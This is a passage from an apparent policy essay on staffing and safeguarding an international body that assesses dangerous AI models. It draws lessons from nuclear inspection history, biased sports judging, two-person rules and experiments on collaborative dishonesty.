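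By Sunday night the five had won access to the full text. The Council's president said it would go to members "with the expertise to assess the risk of proliferation", and UN officials said only the five qualified, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. to get uncensored copy of Iraq declaration*. The United States took the Council's only copy to Washington to duplicate it for the other four. The IAEA could have detected a missing or altered page in the nuclear volumes because it had received them directly from Iraq, but the ten elected members could not have done so.

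Syria, one of the ten elected members, objected. Dawn's *US action angers UNSC members* quoted its ambassador as saying the decision contradicted "every kind of logic the Security Council used to work on". The elected members received their edited copies just before the chief inspector, Hans Blix, was due to give a first assessment. RFE/RL (2002) put the edited version at 3,000 pages. Dawn reported 3,500 pages on chemical, biological and missile programmes, plus 2,000 of the original 2,400 pages on the nuclear programme. On Dawn's figures, the ten received most of the nuclear text but still could not judge what was missing. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reported that Syria's ambassador attended the Council's meeting on the declaration but did not take part, because a state without the full text could not evaluate it.

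The five shared an interest in reading the declaration first, but they disagreed about what to do about Iraq. France and Russia opposed the invasion that the United States and Britain launched three months later. If one of the five had given a slanted reading, another would probably have challenged it. The ten could see the five disagree but had no independent way to tell who was right.

The United States, one of the five, then published some of the material that the restrictions were meant to protect. A government website of captured Iraqi documents, intended to show that the war had been justified, included roughly a dozen papers on Iraq's pre-1991 nuclear research. They contained diagrams and equations that experts called "a basic guide to building an atom bomb", according to The Daily Star's *US posted Iraqi nuclear bomb documents on Internet* (2006). The material included part of a 1996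 draft of an earlier Iraqi declaration. Inspectors had never released the detailed versions of that declaration beyond the five.

Officials had reviewed the papers and cleared them for release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*. *U.S. Reveals WMD Secrets* (2006) reports that IAEA officials protested privately to an American ambassador, but the site stayed up until *The New York Times* asked about the complaints in November 2006. Nobody knows how many people had copied the documents by then. The inspectors had shared the documents only with the right governments, but one of those governments released them for its own political purposes.

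### Clearance and careless handling

International inspectors were careless too. During the 1990s, the United States gave the teams in Iraq maps drawn from secret satellite pictures, on condition that they did not show them to the Iraqis, but inspectors did so almost at once. Iraqi officials then adopted the American numbers for each building. When documents with Iraq's own numbering turned up, the officials refused to explain how the two systems matched, and inspectors worked hard to match them, often without success. Some UNSCOM inspectors also showed the Iraqis secret aerial photographs to save time.

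UNSCOM discovered a more serious lapse in 1995, when it brought a contract interpreter to interview Hussein Kamel after his defection. Kamel said "He works for me!" and told them to get the man out of the room.

Kelley concludes that a future inspectorate needs a standby group of cleared weapon experts, procedures agreed before the first secret document appears, and the habits of people who do classified work. Vetting might have caught the interpreter. It would probably have done less to stop inspectors from showing the maps and photographs, because they were trying to get the job done. Training and strict rules on who may carry a document into a meeting would help more with that problem.

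### Who would be in the circle for AI?

No treaty specifies which states may possess dangerous AI models, so an AI body would have to decide for itself which states' nationals could see the most dangerous documents. The most obvious choices are the states whose companies build the most capable models, chiefly the United States and China. In the hypothetical case, this would admit the assessors from the host state and the accusing state and exclude the other three.

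Whether those two would learn anything new depends on the evidence. The accuser would gain little from the weights if it already had a comparable model, much as France gains little from an old Chinese bomb design. It could gain more from training methods, because a close competitor can use a good idea immediately. The safest reader for those might come from a state with no large AI industry, if that person understood the method well enough to judge it. There may be no safe nationality for reading the folder of working attacks. Even a government that is skilled at finding software flaws may not know about these ones, and any intelligence service could use them until someone fixes the software.

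Nationality is also a weaker guide to expertise in AI than in nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapon engineers mostly work for governments or their laboratories, which can give them security clearances and control what they do next. Many of the best AI engineers work for private companies, often outside their own country. If the body borrowed an engineer from the accuser's company, it would be showing the evidence to a competitor's employee. It could instead recruit government testers and bar them from joining an AI developer for some years afterwards, but that would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

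The membership would also go out of date. The treaty's 1967 cut-off has lasted for decades, but the lagging state in the example might catch up in a year or two, and a fixed list would then exclude a state that already had the capability. Updating the list as capabilities changed would require the body to assess each state's models before deciding who could do assessments, and it might give governments another reason to catch up.

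Limiting access to the host state and the accuser would have one advantage over the arrangement in Libya, where the two governments with access were allies. If the host and the accuser agreed that the model had crossed the threshold, the other three assessors would have good reason to believe them, since that finding hurts the host. If they disagreed, nobody else could settle the matter. They might also agree on a finding of low hazard out of self-interest, since both have companies near the threshold and may prefer to let training continue everywhere. The state that buys its AI from the host would then have to accept their word, much as Syria was expected to do.

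The body could reduce this dependence by using the restricted evidence only in the steps that require it. All five assessors could agree beforehand on the hundred test programs, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, and all five could see the final score. Only the two with access would open the folder and confirm that each counted attack worked. The other three would still have to trust them on that point, but they would know how the test ran and what score would have changed the finding.

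## Having rival states' nationals watch each other

Assessors from rival states have an incentive to expose each other's misconduct, so they don't have to be neutral. Suppose the host state's assessor quietly leaves out the tests on which the model does best. A colleague from an allied state might not report it, but the accuser's assessor has good reason to, because the accuser's government wants the omission exposed. If the accuser's assessor instead plugs a storage device into the machine that holds the weights, the host state's assessor will object, because the host would lose most from the theft.

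Nationals of rival states can watch each other in mixed pairs, doing the same job side by side. The states can also use crossed inspection, in which each state's nationals inspect the other's sites. Crossed inspectors watch the site and its operator, and someone else has to watch the inspectors.

### What a watcher needs

A rival who is willing to report misconduct also needs equal access, enough skill to understand what is happening, and a separate channel for reporting. UNSCOM's French and Russian experts, for example, had no reason to open the camera equipment that hid the American antennas. In an AI assessment, someone who has never run a capability test may not notice that a time limit cuts the model off halfway through each task.

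A watcher exposes a slanted choice only if they see it, recognise it and report it, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. Suppose a watcher from a rival state sees half the steps in a test, recognises 60 per cent of the slanted choices they see, and reports 90 per cent of those they recognise. The chance of exposing a slanted choice is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27 per cent. With a less motivated colleague who reports only half of what they recognise, the chance would be 15 per cent. Letting the rival see every step would raise it from 27 to 54 per cent.

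The reporting channel is hard to design. A watcher who can report only to the team leader has no one to turn to if the leader is the culprit. A private line to the watcher's own government solves that problem, but a disloyal assessor could use it to send secrets. A safer channel would go to a senior official of the international body and carry the allegation without the hazardous evidence.

Rivals also have a reason to report misconduct that never happened, or to treat an honest mistake as a plot, so a rival state's complaint may not prove much. It is informative, though, when a rival doesn't complain. If its assessor saw every test, understood them all and still signed a finding of low hazard, the other states have good reason to believe that finding.

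### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina ran competing nuclear programmes under military governments in the 1970s and early 1980s, and outsiders feared that one or both would build a bomb. In 1991 they set up ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. It is still the world's only two-country nuclear safeguards agency (Dunlap, 2022, *ABACC to the future*). Its inspectors visit 77 facilities, 51 in Argentina and 26 in Brazil, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

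The Brazilian and Argentine governments suggest inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country approves the list. ABACC's secretariat then picks inspectors for each visit, sending Brazilians to Argentine sites and Argentines to Brazilian ones. The inspectors keep their ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and work for ABACC only during missions. *Afternoon Session*, a 1990s talk by Marzo, one of ABACC's Brazilian officers, explains that a team usually paired a safeguards expert with someone who knew how to run that type of plant. The safeguards expert concentrated on the books and measurements, and the plant expert was more likely to notice an undeclared change to the design.

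Before a visit, the inspectors go to ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, where they learn about the facility and collect their equipment and metal seals. The facility's operator accompanies them on site. Afterwards they write a report, return the equipment and update a database, according to ABACC. ABACC has no laboratories of its own, so it generally sends samples from each country to the other for analysis.

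Both inspectors on a crossed team may come from the same country, so they aren't there to check each other's loyalty. The operator's staff can see what the inspectors do on site. But at headquarters, officers from the rival states work side by side. Marzo described each technical area there as having one Brazilian and one Argentine officer, with the top post alternating between the countries every year.

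The paired posts help ABACC most with unannounced inspections. One of Brazil's enrichment plants is on a naval base, and a leaked inspection date would give its operator time to prepare. When Marzo was the Brazilian member of the planning pair, his Argentine counterpart would tell him that an unannounced inspection was likely within the next four weeks, then organise it without him. Marzo learned nothing more until it was over. When the Argentine inspectors arrived, the operator could delay them for two hours at most, and they could go ahead even if no Brazilian official was present.

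During one ABACC inspection, an operator refused to provide some information, and the inspectors told headquarters that they could not reach a conclusion about the facility. The secretariat faxed the four commissioners. One of them told the foreign minister, who told the president, who ordered the people responsible to cooperate. ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, where a problem might wait three months for the next meeting of the Board of Governors.

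This happened quickly because the president wanted the system to work. ABACC could not have compelled the operator, and its commission, with two members from each country, could have split evenly. Marzo said he did not know what would happen if relations between the two countries went bad.

Two rivals that inspect each other could also agree to deceive everyone else. Brazil and Argentina could in principle have covered for each other while both built weapons. The IAEA makes that harder by inspecting the same facilities under an agreement with both states and ABACC, their joint inspection agency, in force since 1994. According to NTI, a research organisation that tracks arms control, the two agencies must draw independent conclusions but avoid unnecessary duplication.

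Those aims conflict. Marzo complained that five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material. IAEA inspectors brought their own measuring instruments from Vienna to stay independent, and used ABACC's only when their own broke. The agencies now inspect jointly, which is cheaper, but an error in a shared instrument or procedure could mislead both.

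ABACC's long inspection record is hard to interpret. Dunlap reports that its experts carried out 114 inspections and 70 visits to check facility designs in 2020. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* puts the total at 3,000 inspections by 2018. Its annual reports record no sign of diversion, which is what one would expect whether both states were honest or hid their cheating well. Because there is no known case of diversion, nobody can say whether an inspector would have caught and exposed one.

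Marzo gave a plausible explanation of why they would. He said the inspectors were proud to represent their countries and knew that a neighbour's secret bomb would be very bad for their own country. He also thought that secret work would be hard to hide because the nuclear community in the two countries was so small that everyone knew everyone. But knowing each other might equally make people reluctant to denounce a colleague.

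The trust also came before the inspection agency. Presidents and technical experts had been visiting each other's sensitive plants since 1987, four years before ABACC existed. Two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014 said that compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and both sides' willingness to accept strict inspections had made it possible. The United States and China have little of that confidence over AI, so crossed inspection would have to work in harder conditions than it did in South America.

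### Resident inspectors at two missile factories

The United States and the Soviet Union started with much less trust. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for an American missile that the treaty banned.

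Votkinsk still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and part of it looked much like part of the banned SS-20. The American inspectors only had to make sure that no SS-20s were leaving in its place. They could do that from the gate, by measuring vehicles and looking inside some containers. They didn't need to tour the production lines, which limited what else they could learn.

The two sides also did not have to agree on a finding. The Americans reported to Washington and the Soviets to Moscow, and diplomats took up any disputes. In March 1990, the two governments were still arguing about how to use a new X-ray machine, so the Soviets moved missiles out of Votkinsk before the American inspectors could image them with it. The inspectors could not stop the shipment, but they could report it to Washington.

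An AI company is harder to monitor at its exits, because model weights can leave through a network cable and a dangerous capability can appear inside the building without anything leaving it. Inspectors would have to see the tests themselves, and would learn far more from these than the Americans did from watching trucks.

### How common the arrangement is

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms-control agreements that records who inspects whom. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53 per cent of mechanisms, while bodies created by the treaty handled 26 per cent and existing outside organisations 21 per cent.

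One practical reason for this pattern is that two states can send inspectors to each other fairly easily, but a hundred states would need thousands of pairings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with the same data, add that outsiders find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Treaty drafters also leaned towards international bodies when suspicion was already high. These bodies handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections (69 per cent), but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms.

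These counts show what states were willing to sign, but they are very little evidence of what worked. A mechanism that inspectors used every week counts the same as one that nobody ever invoked, and a treaty with five mechanisms counts five times as much as a treaty with one. The data also omit agreements that failed because the parties could not settle on inspectors. Both analyses came out of a two-day research sprint, and one assigns the 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements while the other assigns them to 33, though this hardly affects the percentages. A better test of effectiveness would compare how often each kind of inspector detected known violations, but few violations are known, and the worst may never have been detected.

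### Deadlock in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in more troops or better weapons. The armistice defined a neutral state as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. The United Nations Command, which led the forces defending the South, chose Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both communist states allied with the Soviet Union.

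Each side therefore had two members it trusted, and the inspection teams in the field were balanced the same way. Teams were stationed at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and mobile teams could investigate reported violations elsewhere. Officers from both camps saw the same cargo, so on paper the commission met the conditions for rivals to watch each other.

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea had four members and no casting vote. On disputed questions, the Swedes and Swiss tended to take one side and the Poles and Czechoslovaks the other. A two-to-two split could stop an investigation or leave the commission with no agreed conclusion about what its teams had seen. The members also had unequal access. The Swedes and Swiss complained that the North kept their teams from seeing much, while the United Nations Command complained that the Poles and Czechoslovaks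 were free to observe its ports in the South.

In June 1956, the United Nations Command ended the inspections in the South, and the teams on both sides withdrew to the demilitarised zone. A year later, the Command announced that it would stop observing the limit on new weapons because the North had already broken it. The commission continued to exist but had little left to supervise. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, after both countries had stopped being communist and it could no longer count on them.

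ABACC's commission is also split two-two, but it worked because both governments wanted answers, whereas in Korea at least one side benefited from having none. An AI body would probably face the same problem as in Korea, since a tied vote would help the host state just as a missing signature would. Requiring members of both blocs for a quorum wouldn't solve this, because it would give each bloc a veto.

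The body could soften this by separating the right to report from the power to decide. Each assessor could send a signed account of the tests to every member state, even if the other assessors disagreed. The Americans at Votkinsk did not need Soviet consent to tell Washington what they had seen. But several conflicting accounts would not amount to a finding. If the treaty stops a company's training only after a positive finding, someone still has to break the tie.

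### What a neutral colleague does to an umpire

None of these cases shows how much a mixed team reduces bias, because nobody knows what the same inspectors would have reported with different colleagues. Sport provides better measurements because officials make thousands of similar decisions, their nationalities are public, and the rules about who works with whom sometimes change abruptly.

Two umpires control each international cricket match, and until 1994 both came from the home team's country. From 1994, one umpire in each Test match (the five-day form of the game) had to come from a third country, and from 2002 both did.

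Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2015), in *Home bias in officiating*, studied 1,000 Tests played between 1986 and 2012. They counted "leg before wicket" (LBW) decisions, in which the umpire has a few seconds to judge whether the ball would have hit the wicket if the batsman's leg had not blocked it. If so, the batsman is out. The last column of the table gives their estimate of the home team's advantage after allowing for team strength, the host country and the length of the innings (a team's turn at batting).

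| Umpires | Tests | LBWs against home team, per innings | LBWs against visitors, per innings | Estimated home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.28 fewer LBWs |
| One home, one neutral | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.13 fewer LBWs |
| Two neutral | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | Not statistically significant |

With two home umpires, the home team suffered about 19 per cent fewer LBWs than it otherwise would have. The difference is 0.28 decisions per innings, or about one every three or four innings, which can decide a close match. Sacheti and colleagues equate it to roughly one decision per innings, which is too high.

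The three groups of matches come from different periods, so other changes in the game could explain part of the decline. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Fernando and George (2022) therefore compared Tests with one-day internationals, which kept two home umpires after 1994. Relative to one-day internationals, Tests with one neutral umpire had 14 per cent more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23 per cent fewer against the visitors. Decisions that left the umpire little discretion did not change, which suggests that umpires changed their behaviour and players did not.

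A neutral umpire could reduce bias simply by making half the decisions, so Fernando and George looked at matches where they could tell which umpire made each one. Home umpires normally gave 14 per cent more decisions against foreign teams than against their own, but home umpires working with a neutral colleague showed no detectable bias.

The neutral umpire had this effect despite having little ability to check the home umpire's decisions. The second umpire stands to one side, at a poor angle for judging an LBW, and the two almost never discuss decisions. Fernando and George attribute the effect to social pressure, since people want to look fair in front of an outsider. It was strongest when the home umpire had a record of bias, when the neutral umpire was a senior figure, and when the two had never worked together. In matches without a neutral colleague only a few days later, the home umpires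 were as biased as before.

Supervision from a distance reduced bias much less. From 1992, a neutral match referee scored each umpire's performance, and those scores affected promotion and contracts, but Fernando and George found little detectable effect. For an AI body, this suggests putting the second assessor in the room where the tests run and changing the pairs often, since reviewing the work later from headquarters might not have the same effect.

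Fernando and George found no further improvement from adding a second neutral umpire. Sacheti and colleagues' estimate of home advantage does shrink again when both umpires are neutral, but the change is well within their margin of error, so the two studies may not disagree. Fernando and George also reanalysed data on Indian polling booths, where parties representing minorities received more votes if a minority official was present. A second minority official had no further effect.

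Home umpires returned in 2020, when the pandemic restricted travel. *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) compared 63 Tests from that period with 90 from just before it, when all the umpires were neutral. The old bias did not return, and if anything home umpires favoured the visitors, especially in marginal decisions. By then the historical bias was well known, television replayed each decision, and teams could appeal to ball-tracking technology. Intense scrutiny can therefore partly replace a neutral colleague, at least where a machine can show within a minute that an umpire was wrong. AI assessors have no such check when they decide whether it is fair to allow one attempt or fifty.

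### Judges who trade votes

Assessors who write a joint finding are more like a panel of judges than like cricket umpires, who decide alone. A panel can go wrong in a way that a pair of umpires cannot.

Figure skating judges favour their compatriots by 0.45 standard deviations, or nearly half the usual spread among judges marking the same performance. This figure comes from Zitzewitz's earlier study of 16 events in the 2000–01 and 2001–02 seasons, cited in his *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012). The other judges also gave skaters higher marks when a compatriot of the skater was on the panel. Each raised the mark only about a third as much as the compatriot did, but because there were so many of them, they supplied 70 to 75 per cent of the skater's total advantage.

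Zitzewitz's explanation is vote trading, in which a judge supports another country's skater in return for support later. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later retracted the claim. Even when that competition is excluded, the marks in Zitzewitz's data best fitted a split into two blocs, with Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other. Rivalry between judges on these mixed panels did not stop them from making deals with one another.

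Skating's governing body responded by hiding which judge gave which mark, so that a judge could secretly break a corrupt promise. The total benefit of having a compatriot on the panel then rose by about 20 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, so it does not show that secrecy made matters worse, but there is no sign that secrecy helped. After a later change to the scoring system, skaters also benefited from having a compatriot on the panel of a different event, about a quarter as much as from having one on their own panel. National taste in skating does not easily explain this benefit.

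Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, found that ski jumping judges also favoured their compatriots, but the other judges marked those jumpers down slightly, which cancelled the advantage. He attributes the difference from skating to who chooses the judges. Ski jumping's international federation picked the least biased ones for the Olympics, while skating's national federations picked the most biased. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, later examined ski jumping from 2010 to 2017 and again found favouritism, but they did not find that the other judges marked a jumper differently when the jumper's compatriot sat on the panel.

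An AI body's members would have many chances to trade favours. The body might assess the host state's model in spring and the accuser's in autumn, and the two states could offer each other lenient findings. A single assessment gives them less to exchange, although experiments on cheating by pairs suggest that partners who share a gain may cover for each other even without such a trade. The body could make collusion less tempting by choosing the assessors itself, as ski jumping's governing body does with judges, and by not telling them which cases they will work on next.

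A mixed-nationality team could also discount extreme opinions. In freestyle skiing's halfpipe, the score was a plain average of five judges' marks until the 2018–19 season. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest marks do not count. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) compares 29,383 marks from before and after the change. Before it, judges gave male compatriots 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did, on a scale of 100, and female compatriots 0.58 points more. Afterwards the differences were −0.10 and 0.21. These figures include the marks that were later dropped, so the judges themselves had become less partial, perhaps because everyone could see whose marks were dropped. The panels grew at the same time, and an automatic alert for outlying marks followed a season later, so trimming may not explain all of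 the improvement.

Trimming, or dropping the highest and lowest estimates before averaging, protects against one extreme assessor better than against a bloc. Suppose the five assessors each estimate how many of the hundred test programs a skilled attacker could break into with the model's help. The host's assessor says 20, the assessor from the state that buys the host's AI says 30, the one with no stake says 50, the one from the lagging state says 70, and the accuser's says 90. The trimmed average is 50, and it stays at 50 even if the host's assessor says 0. But if the lagging state's assessor is replaced by one from a second customer of the host, who also says 30, the trimmed average falls to about 37. This is below the plain average of 44 because trimming removes the accuser's estimate but keeps both customers' estimates.

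### How far sport carries over

The sporting evidence best supports a modest claim, that nationality affects trained experts' judgement even when they are instructed to be fair. The same is probably true of people assessing AI. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews decades of this research and finds that the known remedies have limited effect and often create new problems. For example, a larger panel dilutes each judge's influence but makes it more likely that a competitor will have a compatriot on it.

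Cricket is weaker evidence for having rivals watch each other, because its second umpire was neutral. No study here tested a home umpire paired with one from the visiting country. Their biases might cancel out, or each umpire might lean further to compensate for the other. Braeunig describes a "competitor bias", in which judges mark down their compatriots' opponents, and the accuser's assessor could easily do the same to the host state's model. A neutral third person might therefore be worth having even when the two rivals watch each other closely.

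The pressures on umpires and AI assessors also differ. An umpire may favour the home side unconsciously, and a respected colleague's presence may be enough to stop it, but embarrassment will not stop an assessor who has decided to cheat on a government's orders. Sports officials also make so many decisions that a small bias shows up in the statistics, whereas an AI body might issue only a few findings a year. Zitzewitz could detect bias in skating with 20 to 25 performances. At four findings a year, an AI body would need five or six years to collect that many, even if its cases were as similar as skating routines.

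Even a large sample cannot show which marks were right. Zitzewitz concedes that a compatriot judge may sometimes be correcting an unfair bias against the skater. Similarly, if the host state's assessor scores the model as less dangerous than everyone else does, the difference alone does not show who is slanting the result. The body would have to rerun the tests.

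## Requiring two people for every sensitive act

Under the two-person rule, nobody may open the safe, load the model or copy a file unless two authorised people are present and both take part. If the two are rivals, neither can begin a theft without the other's participation, whereas a rival who merely watches can object only once the theft has begun.

The US Air Force, which applies the rule to nuclear weapons, also requires that both people know the task and that each can detect a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. An authorised assessor who is present but can't tell a command that runs a test from one that copies the weights offers little protection.

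European airlines adopted a two-person rule that didn't require the second person to be able to recognize an incorrect act. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. The European Union's aviation safety agency then called for a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. A flight attendant can let the captain back in, but usually can't tell from the instruments whether the remaining pilot is flying correctly. By 2017, Germanwings and other German airlines had dropped the practice.

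An organisation can enforce the two-person rule by instruction or by equipment. An instruction to stay together works only while both people obey it. Equipment that takes two people to operate stops a lone insider who ignores the instruction. Most arrangements use both, because equipment cannot make the second person pay attention.

### Two keys in a missile control centre

The underground control centres for America's Minuteman nuclear missiles are the clearest example of enforcement by equipment. Two officers are on duty in each. They keep a code in a sealed envelope, inside a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. When a launch order arrives, they compare its code with the one in the envelope, and both must agree that the order is valid.

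Each officer then puts a launch key into a slot on the control panel, and they turn the keys at the same time. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The missiles launch only after the crew of another control centre has also checked the code and turned its keys, so a launch requires four locks and four keys.

The president can order a launch alone. The officers check that the order is genuine, but they don't judge whether it is wise or whether the president is sane. An AI body could easily copy this weakness. If its director alone can order a copy of the weights sent to another site, the two assessors at the terminal may only confirm the director's signature. A second person would also need to approve the order itself.

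Launching a missile is also a rare and unmistakable act, so it is easy to require two keys for it. Loading the weights onto a machine is similar. Slanting a test is harder to control this way because it can consist of dozens of small choices about time limits, instructions and scoring, each of which looks like ordinary work.

The two keys can belong to two governments instead of two officers of the same government. In 1963, Canada accepted American nuclear warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles under dual-key control, so neither country could use them alone. The host state's assessor and the accuser's could each hold one of two keys needed to access a model's weights. Canada and the United States were allies and each wanted a veto, whereas an AI body would mainly want to prevent theft and would have to accept that either assessor could block access.

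### From missiles to secret documents

The rule is harder to apply to information, because a thief can copy a document and leave the original in place. The United States uses a version called two-person integrity for its most sensitive cryptographic keys, which protect secret messages. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys. The keys are stored in containers with two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. Some rooms are "no-lone zones", where the two people must keep each other and the equipment in sight.

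Those precautions covered the keys, but many system administrators at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could access large numbers of secret documents alone. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as an administrator there, copied a great many and gave them to journalists in 2013. That summer, the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators working on highly classified systems and for anyone moving data onto removable devices. He also planned to automate much of the work and cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent.

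The agency struggled to make these changes. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully introduced the technology to monitor them. Administrators do routine tasks all day, and requiring a second person for each one roughly doubles the labour, which puts managers under pressure to make exceptions.

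An AI body would have fewer people and a shorter list of tasks, so it could be stricter. It might require two people to load or move the weights, connect a storage device, change the test settings, open the folder of working attacks, or send results out of the building. It would have to settle the list of sensitive acts before the assessment, because assessors who argue on the day about what belongs on it will tend to choose whatever is quickest.

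### Second approvers at AI companies

Some AI companies already require a second person to approve access to their model weights. OpenAI described such a rule in June 2024 for storage that holds sensitive model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 security controls it was using. A longer Anthropic report from that month also lists limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits complement two-party authorization because they might give someone other than the two approvers time to notice weights being copied out. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days.

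A second approval can be much weaker than the two-person rule, depending on how a company sets it up. In many computer systems, the approver reads the reason for the request and clicks a button, perhaps from another building. The person who made the request then works alone, so the approver has checked the stated reason but doesn't see how the access is used. For the most dangerous acts, an AI body would want both people at the terminal.

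Anthropic's security standard was also not designed for the insiders an international body has to worry about. Before May 2025, the company's safety policy excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. That month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The controls might still stop such a person, but the standard doesn't require it. An assessor on secondment already works for a government, so the body could not assume that a company's security arrangements would be strong enough.

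### Partners who gain from the same lie

Requiring a second person may make misconduct easier if that person would also profit from it. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested this with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. The first player in each pair rolled a die in private and reported the result. The second player saw that report, then rolled another die in private and reported that result too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. If they differed, neither earned anything. Nobody else could see the dice, so both players could lie without being caught.

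Each pair played 20 rounds. Honest players would match in about one round out of six, but these pairs reported a match in more than four out of five. Weisel and Shalvi also had 36 people play both parts alone, and in other pairs they changed how much one player could earn.

| Who played and what they earned | Matches reported in 20 rounds | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players (expected) | 3.3 | 16.7% |
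| One person playing both parts | 11.0 | 55.0% |
| A pair, both earning the matched number | 16.3 | 81.5% |
| A pair, the second player earning €1 for any match | 12.2 | 61.0% |
| A pair, the second player earning €1 whether or not they matched | 8.3 | 41.5% |

Pairs who shared the profit lied much more than people playing alone. Half of the second players in those pairs reported a match in all 20 rounds and made no attempt to look honest. When the second player had nothing to gain, pairs reported fewer matches than people playing alone, but still more than twice as many as honest players would, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, although only the second player could produce a match. Weisel and Shalvi got similar results when they repeated the two most important conditions in Britain, and doubling the payments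 made no difference.

Later research suggests that these figures are somewhat high. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 123 experimental conditions and 10,923 participants. In versions of the dice game where both partners earned the same, second players reported a match in 52 per cent of rounds on average. To compare different games, the paper also used a scale from 0 (honesty) to 100 (the most profitable lie possible). Groups scored 47 in laboratories but only 13 in the field. Most field studies used the same kinds of games with people the researchers had approached, so the gap may reflect differences in the participants more than in the setting.

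They also found that groups lied less when the lie hurt other participants or a charity than when it hurt only the experimenter's budget. That is mildly encouraging, since a false finding about a dangerous model could hurt many people. But an assessor may see those people as distant and their own country as the one that needs help.

*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. The second players showed no significant cheating in the basic game, and a partner who reported suspiciously high numbers did not make them cheat more. They did cheat when a win also sent a small donation to a charity of their choice. The partner was a computer program, though the players were told otherwise, and Leib and colleagues found less lying in experiments that deceived their participants. Even so, the donation result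 suggests that people find it easier to lie for a good cause, and many assessors would put the cause of serving their country above a rule about test settings.

### Why the risks do not simply multiply

The usual case for the two-person rule is based on multiplying probabilities. If each assessor has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights, and their choices are independent, the chance that both are willing is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But a disloyal assessor may persuade an undecided one. If the partner of a willing thief goes along 30 per cent of the time, the risk is 3 per cent, which is still far below 10 per cent but three times the figure for independent choices.

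The dice games measure how strongly partners' behaviour is correlated. Leib and colleagues looked for players who gave the most profitable report in every round. About 18 per cent of first players and 33 per cent of second players did so. Both partners did so in 12 per cent of pairs, compared with the roughly 6 per cent expected if their behaviour had been unrelated. Lying also increased slightly over the rounds, and pairs whose first player opened with a six later lied far more than other pairs.

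An honest partner can reduce joint cheating. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* (2021) sorted people by how strongly they tended to follow rules before pairing them. Joint cheating was high only when both partners scored low. A body could therefore get much of the benefit by including one strong rule-follower in each pair. But it would also need to know whose rules that person follows, since a conscientious official may keep to the body's procedures only until their home ministry gives a conflicting order.

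### Bribing two officials

Businesses and governments often use the "four-eyes principle", which requires a second approver, to combat corruption. Economists have tested it in bribery games, in which one player can offer money to another, who plays an official, for a favour that harms others.

Two experiments cast doubt on the principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had two officials decide together, and corruption increased even though an honest official could veto the deal. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared groups with individuals in China and Germany and found that groups behaved more corruptly, both when offering bribes and when receiving them.

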